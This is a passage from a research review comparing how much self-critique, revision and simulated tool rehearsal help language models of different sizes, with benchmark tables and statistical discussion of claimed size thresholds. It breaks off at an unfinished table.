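Only the drop for Llama3.1-8B under sequential revision is more than twice its standard error. The same model's drop with ARTIS is borderline. These standard errors treat the two runs as independent, but both runs used the same tasks, which usually makes the difference between them more reliable. The ARTIS drop would be statistically significant at the 5% level if at least seven of the 12 tasks the model solved with ARTIS were among the 22 it solved directly. The model did worse with all three methods, which makes a real loss more likely, although all three comparisons depend on the same direct score.

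The drops for Llama3.3-70B and Qwen3-4B with ARTIS could easily be due to chance. A threshold requires only that weak models fail to gain, but the data are too sparse to show even that. For Qwen3-4B, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 6. The apparent threshold between 4 and 8 billion parameters is also uncertain, since the changes for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B differ by 10 points with a standard error of 5.7.

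The gains for the larger Qwen3 models are better supported because Zeng and colleagues also ran these models on all 800 multi-turn tasks. Qwen3-8B rose from 12.9% to 18.8%, Qwen3-14B from 18.8% to 25.8%, and Qwen3-32B from 21.8% to 30.5%. Each gain is more than three standard errors. For the three models that lost accuracy, they report results on only the 200 base tasks. Including the other 600 would have halved the standard errors.

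On the 20 ACEBench tasks, the process scores were as follows.

| Model | Direct | Sequential revision | ARTIS | Perfect simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 6.7 | 32.1 | 30.6 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6 | 20.0 | 52.1 | – |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2 | 50.0 | 63.3 | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.0 | 25.0 | 36.3 | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 15.0 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 22.9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 11.3 | 14.1 | 21.5 | 23.0 |
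| Llama3.1-8B | 6.5 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 17.5 | 17.9 | 17.5 | 14.9 |

Small differences between these scores are weak evidence. For example, Qwen3-4B scored lower with a perfect simulator than with the trained one, although true replies should be at least as useful as predicted ones. But Qwen3-4B's 24-point gain with ARTIS is about twice the largest standard error it could have. Its scores with the other two methods were also at least 20 points above its direct score. A direct score that was low by chance would inflate all three gains, but a chance error large enough to explain them fully is very unlikely.

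### What the missing minimum could be

Parameter count explains these results poorly. Qwen3-8B and Llama3.1-8B are about the same size, but with ARTIS the Qwen model gained 8.5 points on BFCL and the Llama model lost 5. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large. Llama3.3-70B, the largest model tested, did not gain on either benchmark, which shows that a large model won't necessarily benefit, though there could still be a minimum size.

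Starting accuracy on the task also does not separate the models that benefit from those that don't. Mistral-Small-24B had the lowest starting score on BFCL, 7.5%, and more than doubled it, while both Llama models started higher and did not improve. This is consistent with the formula for repair and damage, in which a low starting score makes it easier for repairs to offset damage.

The remaining explanation is Zeng and colleagues' own, that the models that failed lacked a minimum of reasoning and self-critique. They inferred this from the failure itself and did not measure either skill separately. The perfect simulator offers some independent evidence, because it corrects the tools' replies but leaves the judging, summarising and final execution to the agent's model. With it, Qwen3-4B rose from 16.5% to 24.5% on BFCL, a gain of two standard errors. If that gain is real, a 4-billion-parameter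 model can criticise its own rehearsals well enough to benefit when the replies are correct, and its trouble with ARTIS would come from false replies.

Qwen3-8B scored only 1 point lower with the trained simulator than with a perfect one, but Qwen3-4B scored 9.5 points lower. The smaller model may be worse at noticing doubtful replies. Or it may make calls that the simulator predicts badly, since Qwen3-4B was not among the five models that supplied the simulator's training examples. Comparing the simulator's accuracy on the two models' calls could distinguish between these explanations.

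Llama3.1-8B provides the strongest evidence for a minimum level, because even true tool replies did not help it. Something after the rehearsal must have failed, but poor self-critique is only one possibility. The model might judge its attempts well but summarize them badly, ignore a good summary, or lose track of a long prompt. The format could also be the problem, since the agent must write its calls in a fixed notation and add nothing else. After training, however, the same model was the best simulator Zeng and colleagues tried, so its weakness as an agent did not extend to predicting what tools return.

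### Which parts of ARTIS matter

Zeng and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with parts of the procedure removed. Without the summary, the agent had to read all its rehearsals in full before acting, and Qwen3-8B scored lower than when it acted directly. Qwen3-32B was much less affected. Without evaluations or a summary, both models scored lower than when they acted directly, and Qwen3-32B did worse the more rehearsals it had to read.

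Qwen3-8B writes its own summaries, so it can apparently find a sound plan in several transcripts when it does only that, but not while also choosing its next tool call. This is a limit on handling long, noisy text, and summarizing the transcripts in a separate step overcomes it. The simpler loop has no summary, which may also explain why it collapsed when the model generated the tools' replies itself.

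A larger evaluator did not reliably help an 8-billion-parameter agent, which improved notably only when the evaluator and the summariser were both Qwen3-32B. Accuracy rose with the evaluator's pass rate, the share of rehearsals it judged correct. Zeng and colleagues interpret a high pass rate as skill in recognising good attempts, but an evaluator that was merely lenient would also pass many rehearsals.

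More rehearsals soon stopped helping. With the full procedure, Qwen3-8B scored 25.0% after one rehearsal and 29.5% after five, which required generating about 34 times as many tokens as acting directly. With eight to fifteen rehearsals, it scored between 27.5% and 30.5%, with no clear trend.

The method also did little for single-step tasks. On BFCL's single-turn tasks, Qwen3-8B went from 73.9% to 74.3% and Qwen3-32B stayed at 79.6%. On ACEBench's single-turn tasks, Qwen3-32B fell from 70.5% to 67.5%. These models still had plenty of errors to repair and had already shown that they could use ARTIS, so the lack of a gain must be due to the task. Zeng and colleagues suggest that there is little to explore in a single step, and that a wrong simulated reply can make a model revise a good answer.

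### Small agents with outside information

Other experiments find gains in models as small as those that failed with ARTIS, or smaller, when the method gives the model information beyond its own judgment. *MENSA* (Chang, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) uses simulation in a less demanding way. The prompt includes the instruction "Keep going until the task completes", so at each step the model writes its next action and then the actions and results it expects to follow. The agent carries out the next action. A program uses the imagined continuation only to search the agent's stored past experience for similar episodes, which it adds to the prompt. An inaccurate forecast can therefore still be useful if it retrieves a relevant episode.

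Chang and colleagues tested seven models on ScienceWorld, a text-based environment in which the agent performs elementary science experiments. Each model had five episodes per task to build experience. Scores run from 0 to 100. The baselines are Reflexion; ReAct, in which the model reasons before each action; and SSO, which extracts reusable skills from past episodes and asks the model to name its next subgoal.

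| Model | ReAct | Reflexion | SSO | MENSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 17.9 | 20.6 | 10.5 | 29.9 |
| Phi-3-mini (4B) | 6.5 | 7.2 | 20.7 | 32.6 |
| Phi-3-small (7B) | 18.1 | 23.6 | 26.4 | 58.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 24.5 | 26.4 | 13.1 | 44.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 26.7 | 31.9 | 41.6 | 45.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.9 | 31.2 | 30.7 | 42.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.4 | 25.9 | 54.5 | 70.3 |

MENSA scored at least 12 points higher than ReAct with every model, including the one with 2 billion parameters. Reflexion's gains were small at every model size, but it lowered no model's score. Most of MENSA's benefit seems to come from stored experience rather than forecasting. Llama-3-8B scored 41.4 when it retrieved memories using only the current situation, and 45.0 when it also used the forecast. Forecasting three steps ahead worked best. Longer forecasts did worse, partly because the models could not predict later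 steps well.

The SSO results come closer to showing a threshold on a particular skill, planning. SSO lowered the scores of Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B and raised those of the other five models. Chang and colleagues had measured planning separately with an existing test, T-Eval. The two models that got worse scored 56.1 and 44.4 on it, while the other five scored at least 60.5. Chang and colleagues conclude that SSO needs good planning because it relies on the model to infer subgoals. The separate planning scores make this better evidence than the failures alone, but the boundary falls between two models only 4.4 points apart, and Chang and colleagues identified it after seeing the results. They also ran SSO on instruction-tuned models but most of the small ReAct agents on base models, so some of the losses could come from the change of model.

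*Three Roles, One Model* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues, 2026) uses Qwen3-8B as a summariser, an agent and a corrector on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate nine everyday applications. The summariser shortens the history but keeps passwords, access tokens and results word for word. The corrector sees the agent's proposed code, the documentation for the functions in it and, if the previous step failed, the latest execution result. It does not see the conversation, so that it will not repeat the agent's mistaken reasoning.

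Success rose from 5.4% to 8.9% at full precision, and from 3.0% to 5.9% with a compressed version of the model that could read longer prompts. McClendon and colleagues describe this as roughly doubling performance. The benchmark has 168 tasks, so the gains amount to six and five more tasks solved, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. All the successes at full precision were on the easiest third of the tasks, where the success rate rose from 15.8% to 26.3%. On the hardest tasks, the corrector sometimes invented placeholder access tokens because it could not see the real ones.

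The types of failure changed as the design would predict. In the compressed model, failures from wrong function parameters fell from 29 to 15, while reasoning or planning failures rose from 43 to 54. GPT-4o classified the failures, so the counts are rough. They are consistent with the idea that an 8-billion-parameter model can correct a parameter name when given the documentation but cannot repair a bad plan.

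FAMA, the method that Saeidi and colleagues propose, uses a stronger model to help the agent. They analyse the agent's failures and select helpers for its most common errors, such as one that extracts the relevant company rules or one that suggests a tool. All the helpers run on Qwen2.5-72B. On simulated retail customer service, Qwen3-4B rose from 24.9% without helpers to 34.6%, Qwen3-14B from 32.6% to 37.9%, Qwen3-32B from 38.0% to 40.5%, and Qwen2.5-72B from 43.5% to 44.2%. It makes sense that larger agents gained less, because a 72-billion-parameter helper has less to add when the agent is nearly as strong. Saeidi and colleagues chose the helpers by studying failures on the same benchmarks, which may inflate the gains. Still, the results suggest that a 4-billion-parameter agent can follow good advice, whether or not it could have produced it.

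### Planning and self-testing at different sizes

In games, smaller models sometimes seem to benefit more than larger ones. Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models on Dynamic Tasks*, tested four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. After each move, the model reflects on the play so far. It then predicts up to three moves ahead, estimates the rewards, and chooses the next action. As in the simpler loop that failed for Qwen3-8B, the model has to predict how the environment will respond without outside help.

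In Messenger, the player delivers a message while avoiding an enemy. Adding reflection and planning together raised Mistral-Nemo-12B's median score from −0.20 to 1.00 and lowered Llama3.3-70B's from 0.10 to −1.00. Wong and colleagues conclude that such prompting mainly benefits smaller models on complex games. But each median comes from three runs, and with the planner both models' scores ranged from −1 to 1.

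Their follow-up with Mistral-Nemo-12B weakens the conclusion. Over five runs, the model delivered the message in 7.0% of episodes without help and 7.8% with reflection and planning. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with three disks, it never reached the goal with or without the planner, while random moves succeeded 2% of the time. With two disks, the planner raised its success rate from 2% to 26%, still below the 32% achieved by random moves.

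The clearest result is that reflection and planning lowered scores on an easy game, a choice between two slot machines. The best strategy is to find the machine that pays more and stay with it. Llama3-8B's median score fell from 40.4 to 34.0 and DeepSeek-R1-14B's from 41.0 to 32.1, and for both models the worst run without help beat the best run with it. The added steps kept producing advice to try both machines, even when one was clearly better. Llama3.3-70B's median fell only from 41.7 to 40.0, so the larger model was hurt less by the bad advice on this game, although it didn't need advice to play well.

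The sharpest difference between model sizes comes from a much harder task. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (November 2026) let four Qwen3.5 models, with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, edit their own weights. Each model received graded answers to practice problems and could write code that changed its weights, but could not use ordinary training. It could also run the edited and original versions on the same problems. The edits are permanent, unlike the revisions in ARTIS, but the models produce them through a similar loop of trial, evaluation and revision.

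The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit, and about nine in ten of its attempts to run code failed. The 4-billion-parameter model made edits that left it unable to solve any test problem and withdrew them at the end. The 9-billion-parameter model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy on new mathematics problems from 47.5% to zero. Only the 27-billion-parameter model improved itself, and its largest gain was 6.6 points on 490 new problems.

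This comparison gives the largest model some advantages. It had several sessions, and the successful ones had a lower limit on answer length, which left time for more tests. Its best sessions also included a final check on reserved problems. In its one session with the same answer limit as the smaller models, it withdrew its edit and gained nothing, which was still better than submitting a harmful edit.

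Fan and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, in which each model had to repair a copy of itself that had a small block of its weights overwritten with noise. A repair was certain to exist, and all four sizes had the same tools and limits. The 27-billion-parameter model raised the copy's accuracy from zero to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. None of the smaller models restored any accuracy. For this task and model family, some necessary ability appears between 9 and 27 billion parameters, but each size had only one repair session, so the boundary could be less sharp than it looks.

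The 4- and 9-billion-parameter models both wrote working code and ran at least a dozen tests on the damaged copy. Both submitted their edits even though the tests showed that the edited copies still solved nothing, so a lack of feedback does not explain their failure.

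## Self-critique on fixed question sets, from small models to frontier models

Agent tasks combine self-critique with tool calls, long prompts and decisions about when to act. Testing self-critique on a fixed set of questions removes most of these. Each model answers, criticises its answer under a standard prompt and answers again, and the experimenters compare the two scores. If self-critique requires a minimum model size, running this procedure on models of many sizes should show where the gains begin.

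### The first reports of a size effect

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained five OpenAI models to summarise one aspect of a text, then to criticise and revise the summary. In one example, the summary described a story as set in a medieval kingdom, the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game, and the revision added that the game was Minecraft.

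The models also learned to rate answers and critiques. To revise a summary, a model wrote several critiques, used the one it rated most helpful, and kept the revision only if it rated the revision above the original. Revision clearly improved the larger models' summaries but did little or nothing for the smaller models' summaries. The option of keeping the original had protected the small models from their own bad revisions. When the researchers removed that option, the small models were exceptionally bad at revising from a critique.

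All five models learned from the same human-written critiques and revisions, so an unfamiliar prompt cannot explain why the small ones failed. Most later studies lack this safeguard. But the experiment does not give a minimum number of parameters, because the five models had different pre-training and Saunders and colleagues ranked them by how well they predicted the human-written examples. "Larger" means better on that measure. They also saw "no strong reason" to treat the improvement with scale as a fundamental trend, and found the improvement less consistent on artificial tasks such as adding numbers and alphabetizing words.

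One reason for doubt is that as models improve, they become better critics, but their answers also get harder to fault. Human readers found nothing to criticise in fewer than 15% of the weakest model's summaries and in more than 30% of the best model's. In this experiment the critics improved faster. Song and colleagues later paired different models and found that the gain from checking rises with the checker's ability and falls with the ability of the model that wrote the answers. When a model checks its own work, the gain could therefore rise or fall as the model improves.

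The 2023 papers that introduced Reflexion and self-refinement each described a weaker model that did not benefit from the method. Shinn and colleagues found no gain on the HumanEval programming tasks for StarChat-beta, a coding model with about 16 billion parameters. The model also wrote its own tests, so poor tests could have caused the failure as easily as poor reflection.

Madaan and colleagues tried Vicuna-13B, a chat model with 13 billion parameters. It could write first answers, but it often failed to produce criticism in the required format. Even when the researchers supplied the criticism, the model tended to repeat its answer or invent a conversation. They had not adapted their prompts to Vicuna, which could explain these failures.

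StarChat and Vicuna are both above the 10-billion-parameter boundary proposed in later papers. Qwen3-8B, which is about two years newer and much smaller, gained from ARTIS, even though ARTIS demands more of a model than either of these methods. Adding parameters was therefore not the only way to provide what the 2023 models lacked.

In Madaan and colleagues' results for stronger models, the gains from self-refinement varied widely by task. GPT-4 gained more than GPT-3.5 on all seven tasks, as a size effect would predict. In dialogue, judges preferred GPT-4's revised reply to its first one 74.6% of the time. On school mathematics, however, GPT-3.5 gained nothing, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 gained only 0.2 points each. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the mathematics answers. Gains exceeded 5 points when an outside source identified the wrong answers. If models need a minimum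 level of ability to find their own mistakes in mathematics, GPT-4, the best model of early 2023, had not reached it.

### Losses below 10 billion parameters

Yan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Entrospect*, make the most explicit claim about size, which is that ordinary self-refinement does not reliably improve answers from models with 10 billion parameters or fewer. They tested four such models, compressed to save memory, on 600 problems from the MATH benchmark. The table gives the percentage solved. Chain-of-thought prompting has the model reason step by step, and Entrospect is their redesign of the self-refinement loop.

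| Model | Plain prompt | Chain of thought | Self-Refine | Entrospect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 94.2 | 91.3 | 88.5 | 98.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.2 | 83.8 | 73.0 | 86.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.7 | 73.7 | 44.3 | 80.5 |
| GLM-4-9B | 55.0 | 65.8 | 56.8 | 69.7 |

Self-Refine scored below chain-of-thought prompting with every model. The plain prompt is probably the fairer comparison, because Self-Refine starts from an answer to the bare question. Compared with the plain prompt, Llama-3.1-8B lost the most, 17.4 points, though it is not the smallest model. The two Qwen-based models lost between 5 and 6 points, and GLM-4-9B gained 1.8, which could be chance. On a second benchmark, where the model judges whether a given answer is correct, Self-Refine changed the scores by between −1.0 and +3.0 points, too little to distinguish from chance with 200 items.

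Ten billion parameters was the upper limit on the size of the models Yan and colleagues tested, not a size at which they saw the results change.

Their redesign, Entrospect, also weakens the case for a minimum. The model writes its criticism as a list of separate suggestions. A program measures how much each suggestion raises the model's confidence in a rewritten answer, using the probabilities the model assigns to the answer's words. The model then revises using only the best suggestion, and the loop stops when two successive answers mean nearly the same thing. Although the loop uses no outside information, all four models did better with Entrospect than with chain-of-thought prompting on both benchmarks, by 2.2 to 7.1 points on MATH.

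Part of Entrospect's gain comes from stopping at the right time. It lost up to 8.9 points on MATH when it ran for five fixed rounds. But its smallest lead over Self-Refine was 9.9 points, so the timing does not explain the whole gain. The likely explanation is that these models write both useful and harmful criticism, and ordinary self-refinement makes them act on all of it.

Yan and colleagues also tested the four models on 100 difficult science questions from GPQA. The models got between 0 and 10 right with Self-Refine and between 14 and 24 with Entrospect. GPQA questions normally have four options, so guessing would get about 25 right. Unless the researchers left out the options, the scoring program must have failed to read many of the answers, and the same problem could have contributed to the losses on MATH.

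Newer models show a similar pattern of losses. In *SIEVE*, Kim studied six Qwen3.5 and Gemma4 models with 2 to 31 billion parameters. A simple self-check improved none of them on GSM8K, the school mathematics set. Qwen3.5-4B lost 15.5 points. Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-E4B lost less, and their losses could be due to chance.

To lose that much, Qwen3.5-4B must have changed at least 15.5% of all its answers from right to wrong. Only the smaller models had clear losses. This looks like a threshold for avoiding harm rather than for benefiting, since the larger models did not gain either. On HumanEval, the Gemma models scored slightly higher after checking their own work, but again the differences could be chance. Kim concludes that the reliability of self-verification in small models is "not a simple function of scale".

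*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), which studies models that judge their own answers, reaches the same view. Reliability improved from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters in Qwen models, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B was less reliable than its size would suggest.

Kim also tested a stronger outside checker, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, on GSM8K answers. It rejected between 0% and 14.4% of the correct answers, depending on which model wrote them, and accepted up to 89.5% of a Gemma model's wrong answers. The 89.5% figure may rest on few cases, because models of this generation get most of GSM8K right. Still, a small model that revises whenever such a checker rejects its answer will change some correct answers and may keep most of its wrong ones.

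### Reasoning quality and the proposed capacity threshold

In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, Advani (2026) scored the reasoning behind models' answers instead of the answers. Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B worked through school mathematics, science questions, and questions that require facts from several documents. Each model did so under four conditions: an ordinary prompt, self-critique, an instruction to verify each step, and supplied relevant text. This produced 10,734 reasoning traces.

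Three larger language models graded every step of a reasoning trace as right (1), partly flawed (0.5) or wrong (0), and the trace's score is the average over its steps. Advani calls a trace flawed if it scores below 0.8. 50% to 69% of each tested model's correct answers came with flawed reasoning. For example, a model asked for 15% of 80 might write "80 × 0.2 = 12", which has the wrong multiplier and the wrong product but ends in the right answer.

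Self-critique and step-by-step verification lowered the reasoning score in 78% of the combinations of model and task. The average effects were small. Advani reports a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores) of −0.14 for self-critique and −0.15 for verification. With roughly 300 traces per condition, a d of −0.14 in a single combination is less than two standard errors from zero, though the evidence is stronger because most combinations show a decline.

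Supplying relevant text raised the score by 0.41 on average. The gain was largest, up to 0.93, on questions that need facts from several documents, and close to zero on the science questions. Advani gave the models text already known to be relevant, so a real search system would probably help less. The gain on school mathematics, between 0.23 and 0.43, is harder to interpret. Those problems contain all the facts a solver needs, so the supplied text may have revealed part of the solution.

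Advani's explanation is that small models produce "pseudo-reflection", text that looks like reflection but adds new errors. The evidence is a breakdown of flawed steps by type. Under self-critique, the share of calculation errors fell from 60.3% to 56.1%, while invented facts and logical leaps made up more of the total. But a fall in one type's share raises the combined share of the others, even if no new errors appear. The share of invented facts rose even more when the models had relevant text, from 25.2% to 29.7%, even though their reasoning improved in that condition.

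Advani infers from these results that self-reflection has a "capacity threshold" that models with 7 to 9 billion parameters do not reach. All the models tested are in that range, so the data do not show that larger models would do better. Advani leaves finding the threshold, perhaps at 40 to 70 billion parameters or more, to future work. The published effects are also on reasoning scores, so they do not show whether self-critique made the final answers less accurate.

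### Large models that also fail to gain

Other studies have covered models of the size Advani suggests, and much larger ones. *REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 difficult problems in 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items, and an answer passes only if GPT-4.1 judges that it meets all of them. In self-refinement, the model could revise its answer up to four times and decided when to stop. In guided refinement, after each attempt it received the checklist items that its answer had failed. The table gives the percentage of answers that passed.

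| Model | First answer | After self-refinement | After guided refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2.6 | 1.6 | 44.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.8 | 5.2 | 53.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 6.2 | 3.7 | 57.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 69.7 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6.1 | 5.8 | 64.9 |
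| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |

Across all 34 models, self-refinement changed the score by between −2.5 and +2.6 points. A 32-billion-parameter model had the largest loss. Some proprietary reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gained about 2 points, but the gap between them and the rest is so small that it would be hard to distinguish models that can refine their work from those that cannot.

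The test is also insensitive at the low end. Llama-3.1-8B went from 14 passing answers to 10, but a revision that raised an answer from three satisfied items to seven would not have counted as an improvement.

Lee and colleagues write that smaller open models "cannot perform either self-refinement or guided refinement", but their results contradict the claim about guided refinement. With guidance, the 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 0.5% to 22.7%, and the 7-billion-parameter model reached 44.8%. Within the DeepSeek family, the benefit of guidance grows steadily with size, without a sudden jump, and Llama-3.1-405B benefited less than the 70-billion-parameter version. The checklist items come from official marking criteria or reference answers, so some of them probably reveal what to add, though a model still has to understand such a hint to use it.

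The obstacle for larger models seems to be finding what is wrong with their answers. Lee and colleagues gave two models the full checklist of criteria during self-refinement, without telling them how to meet it, and Llama-3.1-70B reached 48.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 75.8%. When models received only half of the checklist, they fixed those items and made little progress on the rest. Lee and colleagues did not report the full-checklist test for a small model, so it is unclear whether the same obstacle explains the small models' failure.

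In the first revision by DeepSeek-R1, the full model with 671 billion parameters, 1.4% of judgements went from wrong to right and 2.6% from right to wrong. That works out to a repair rate of about 2.6% and a damage rate of 5.7%, which falls short of the break-even condition. The model also wrote about 70% less reasoning after its first attempt. In one example, it first tried several approaches to a probability problem, but by the third attempt it mostly confirmed that its earlier solution was consistent.

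*RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested self-critique in six large models on eight question sets. Five of the models lost accuracy on average, mostly because of two multiple-choice sets, GPQA and MMLU-STEM. The second column of figures excludes those two sets.

| Model | Average change, all eight sets | Average change without GPQA and MMLU-STEM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | −4.3 | −2.4 |
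| Mistral Large (123B) | −1.8 | +0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | −5.1 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −2.9 | −0.5 |
| GPT-4o | −4.6 | −1.5 |
| o1-mini | +3.3 | +12.9 |

Tang and colleagues suggest that specialised subjects make self-critique harder. But after self-critique, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o scored 22.1% and 24.2% on GPQA, no better than guessing. So the critique prompt may have disrupted how they gave their answers.

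The gain for o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, should be interpreted with similar caution. It improved most on two sets where its first score was surprisingly low. Its score rose from 20.1% to 44.1% on College Math and from 68.1% to 87.5% on ARC, a set of science questions. The other five models all scored at least 40.1% on College Math and 86.7% on ARC at the first attempt, although o1-mini beat them all on the hardest mathematics. It may have reached the right answers at first but not presented them in the expected form until the second prompt. Its scores on GPQA and MMLU-STEM each fell by more than 20 points.

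These results give little support for a threshold between 10 and 70 billion parameters, because Llama-3.1-70B lost accuracy in RealCritic and gained nothing in REFINEBENCH.

Choosing among finished answers works better than rewriting them, but strong models make mistakes here too. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain had two recent models write eight answers to each of 86 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. GPT-5.4-mini wrote at least one right answer on 47 problems (54.7%) but chose a right one on only 36 (41.9%).

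Jain reports that this recovers 36% of the possible gain. If the gain is measured from the accuracy of a single attempt, which would be about 35%, letting the model choose added roughly 7 points. Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43% of the possible gain.

Jain finds that the gap between how often a model produces a right answer and how often it picks that answer out was wider, in percentage points, for the stronger of the two models tested. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and a model that solves more problems has more right answers to overlook. Jain also concludes that an outside verifier helps only if it is at least as capable as the model it checks. A stronger verifier added 3.5 points and a weaker one subtracted 2.3, which on 86 problems is a gain of three problems and a loss of two.

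### Weaker models that repair more of their errors

Li asked models to revise only their wrong answers on 500 of the harder GSM8K problems. Li reports that two weaker models corrected their errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one, the opposite of what we would expect if self-critique required a minimum level of ability. Li calls this result the accuracy-correction paradox.

| Model | First-answer accuracy | Errors repaired in one revision | 95% confidence interval |
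|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 45 of 168 (26.8%) | 20–34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 43 of 148 (29.1%) | 22–37% |
| DeepSeek | 94.0% | 5 of 30 (16.7%) | 6–35% |

DeepSeek made so few errors that its interval covers nearly the whole range of the other two. It fixed five errors, and would have fixed eight at the other models' rate. A version with up to three rounds of checking and solving again provides better evidence. In that version, GPT-3.5 repaired 67.9% of its errors, Claude 60.8% and DeepSeek 20.0%, and the intervals do not overlap.

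Li's explanation, that stronger models make deeper errors, relies on the models to classify their own errors, although Claude had recognised only 10.1% of its wrong solutions as wrong. Selection alone may explain the result. When a model gets 94% right, its remaining errors are on the problems it finds hardest and any that have a faulty answer key, while GPT-3.5 fails many problems that it could solve on another try. Comparing how well the models repair errors would require both to revise the same wrong answers.

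Claude's results also show that a model can repair errors without recognising them. Claude repaired 29.1% of its errors but recognised far fewer, whereas GPT-3.5 recognised 81.5% and repaired 26.8%. Claude presumably solved many problems afresh when told to check its work. If so, a test of error detection would underestimate how much revision can improve its answers.

Li did not measure how many right answers the models changed to wrong ones, so the results do not show whether any of the models would gain overall. GPT-3.5 corrected 45 wrong answers, so it would gain if it spoiled fewer than 13.6% of its 332 right ones. DeepSeek corrected only five and had 470 right answers, so it would have to spoil fewer than 1.1% of them. Qwen3.5-4B's loss of 15.5 points shows that a small model may still spoil more answers than it corrects.

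### Why the scores do not isolate size

Comparing scores across models doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the models also differ in other ways. Starting accuracy alone can reverse a result. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 94.2% of the problems at first, so to break even it had to repair errors at 16 times the rate at which it damaged right answers. GLM-4-9B started at 55.0% and needed a ratio of only 1.2. Choosing harder problems for stronger models would even out the starting scores, but then the models would be revising different kinds of mistakes.

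Models of different sizes often differ in training too. A 70-billion-parameter model from one company has usually seen different data from another company's 8-billion-parameter model, and has been trained differently to follow instructions. Lu and colleagues found that models often favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning, and that post-training can strengthen this bias. Such training may therefore improve a model's answers while making it worse at noticing its own errors. Comparing sizes within one family removes some of these differences, so the Llama and DeepSeek rows in REFINEBENCH are more informative than the contrast between Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-5.

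Differences in release date add to the problem, because the small models in these studies range from 2024 releases such as Llama-3-8B to Qwen3.5. A newer model may have been trained to check its work, or trained on problems very similar to those in the test. Either could change how much it gains from self-critique, even at the same parameter count.

Giving every model the same prompt can also make a comparison unfair, because the wording favours the models for which the researchers wrote it, as with Vicuna. Yan and colleagues turned losses into gains for small models by changing the procedure, so a failure under one procedure does not show that a model lacks the ability. Researchers could instead adapt the prompt to each model, but they would need to put equal effort into every model and test on different questions from the ones they used to adjust the wording.

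RealCritic's cross-critique condition controls for several of these differences at once. Every critic receives the same solutions, written by other models, and about half are correct, so all critics have the same errors to fix and the same correct answers to preserve. Their average scores after revision ranged from 55.1% for GPT-4o to 65.6% for o1-mini.

A critic can also do well in this test by ignoring the solution it is given and solving the problem from scratch. Tang and colleagues adjusted their prompt and added a check to discourage this, but Llama-3.1-70B scored almost the same as a critic (55.8%) as when it answered directly (56.0%). The main results also include no critic with fewer than 70 billion parameters, so they lack the comparison that would be most useful for judging small models.

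## Replacing one part of the loop at a time

When revision fails to help a model, the final score does not show which role the model performed badly. An experimenter can find out by replacing the model in one role and keeping it in the others. Suppose the 8-billion-parameter booking model still chooses flight B after criticising its own choice. If it switches to flight C when a better model writes the criticism, it can follow good criticism but not produce it.

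One part of the loop can be replaced with a larger model or with correct information, such as an answer key or the position of the mistake. Using a larger model tests whether size matters in that role, while supplying correct information tests how much the loop would gain if the model performed that role perfectly. The results can differ. If large models criticise about as badly as small ones, a larger critic will change little, even if accurate criticism would help a lot.

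### Different sizes in each role

In *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, Yang, Harris and colleagues (August 2026) varied the size of the generator, the critic and the refiner separately. They used Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion. Each answer went through one round of criticism and revision. To test the Qwen critics, for example, they kept the generator and refiner at 32 billion parameters and tried each size of critic. They then repeated the Qwen experiments with the fixed roles at 14 and at 8 billion parameters. In the Gemma experiments, the fixed roles had 27 billion.

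The five tasks differ in how they reward a partly correct answer. A meeting plan counts only if it satisfies every constraint on time and travel. Logic puzzles are scored by the share of cells filled in correctly, and news summaries by the share of reference highlights covered. A program must run faster and still work. In the last task, the model supplies a missing sentence in a story, and GPT-4 scores how well it fits. The table gives the difference between the best and worst scores as the size of the model in one role changed, with the models in the other roles fixed at 32 billion parameters for Qwen and 27 billion for Gemma.

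| Task | Generator (Qwen / Gemma) | Critic (Qwen / Gemma) | Refiner (Qwen / Gemma) |
|---|---|---|---|
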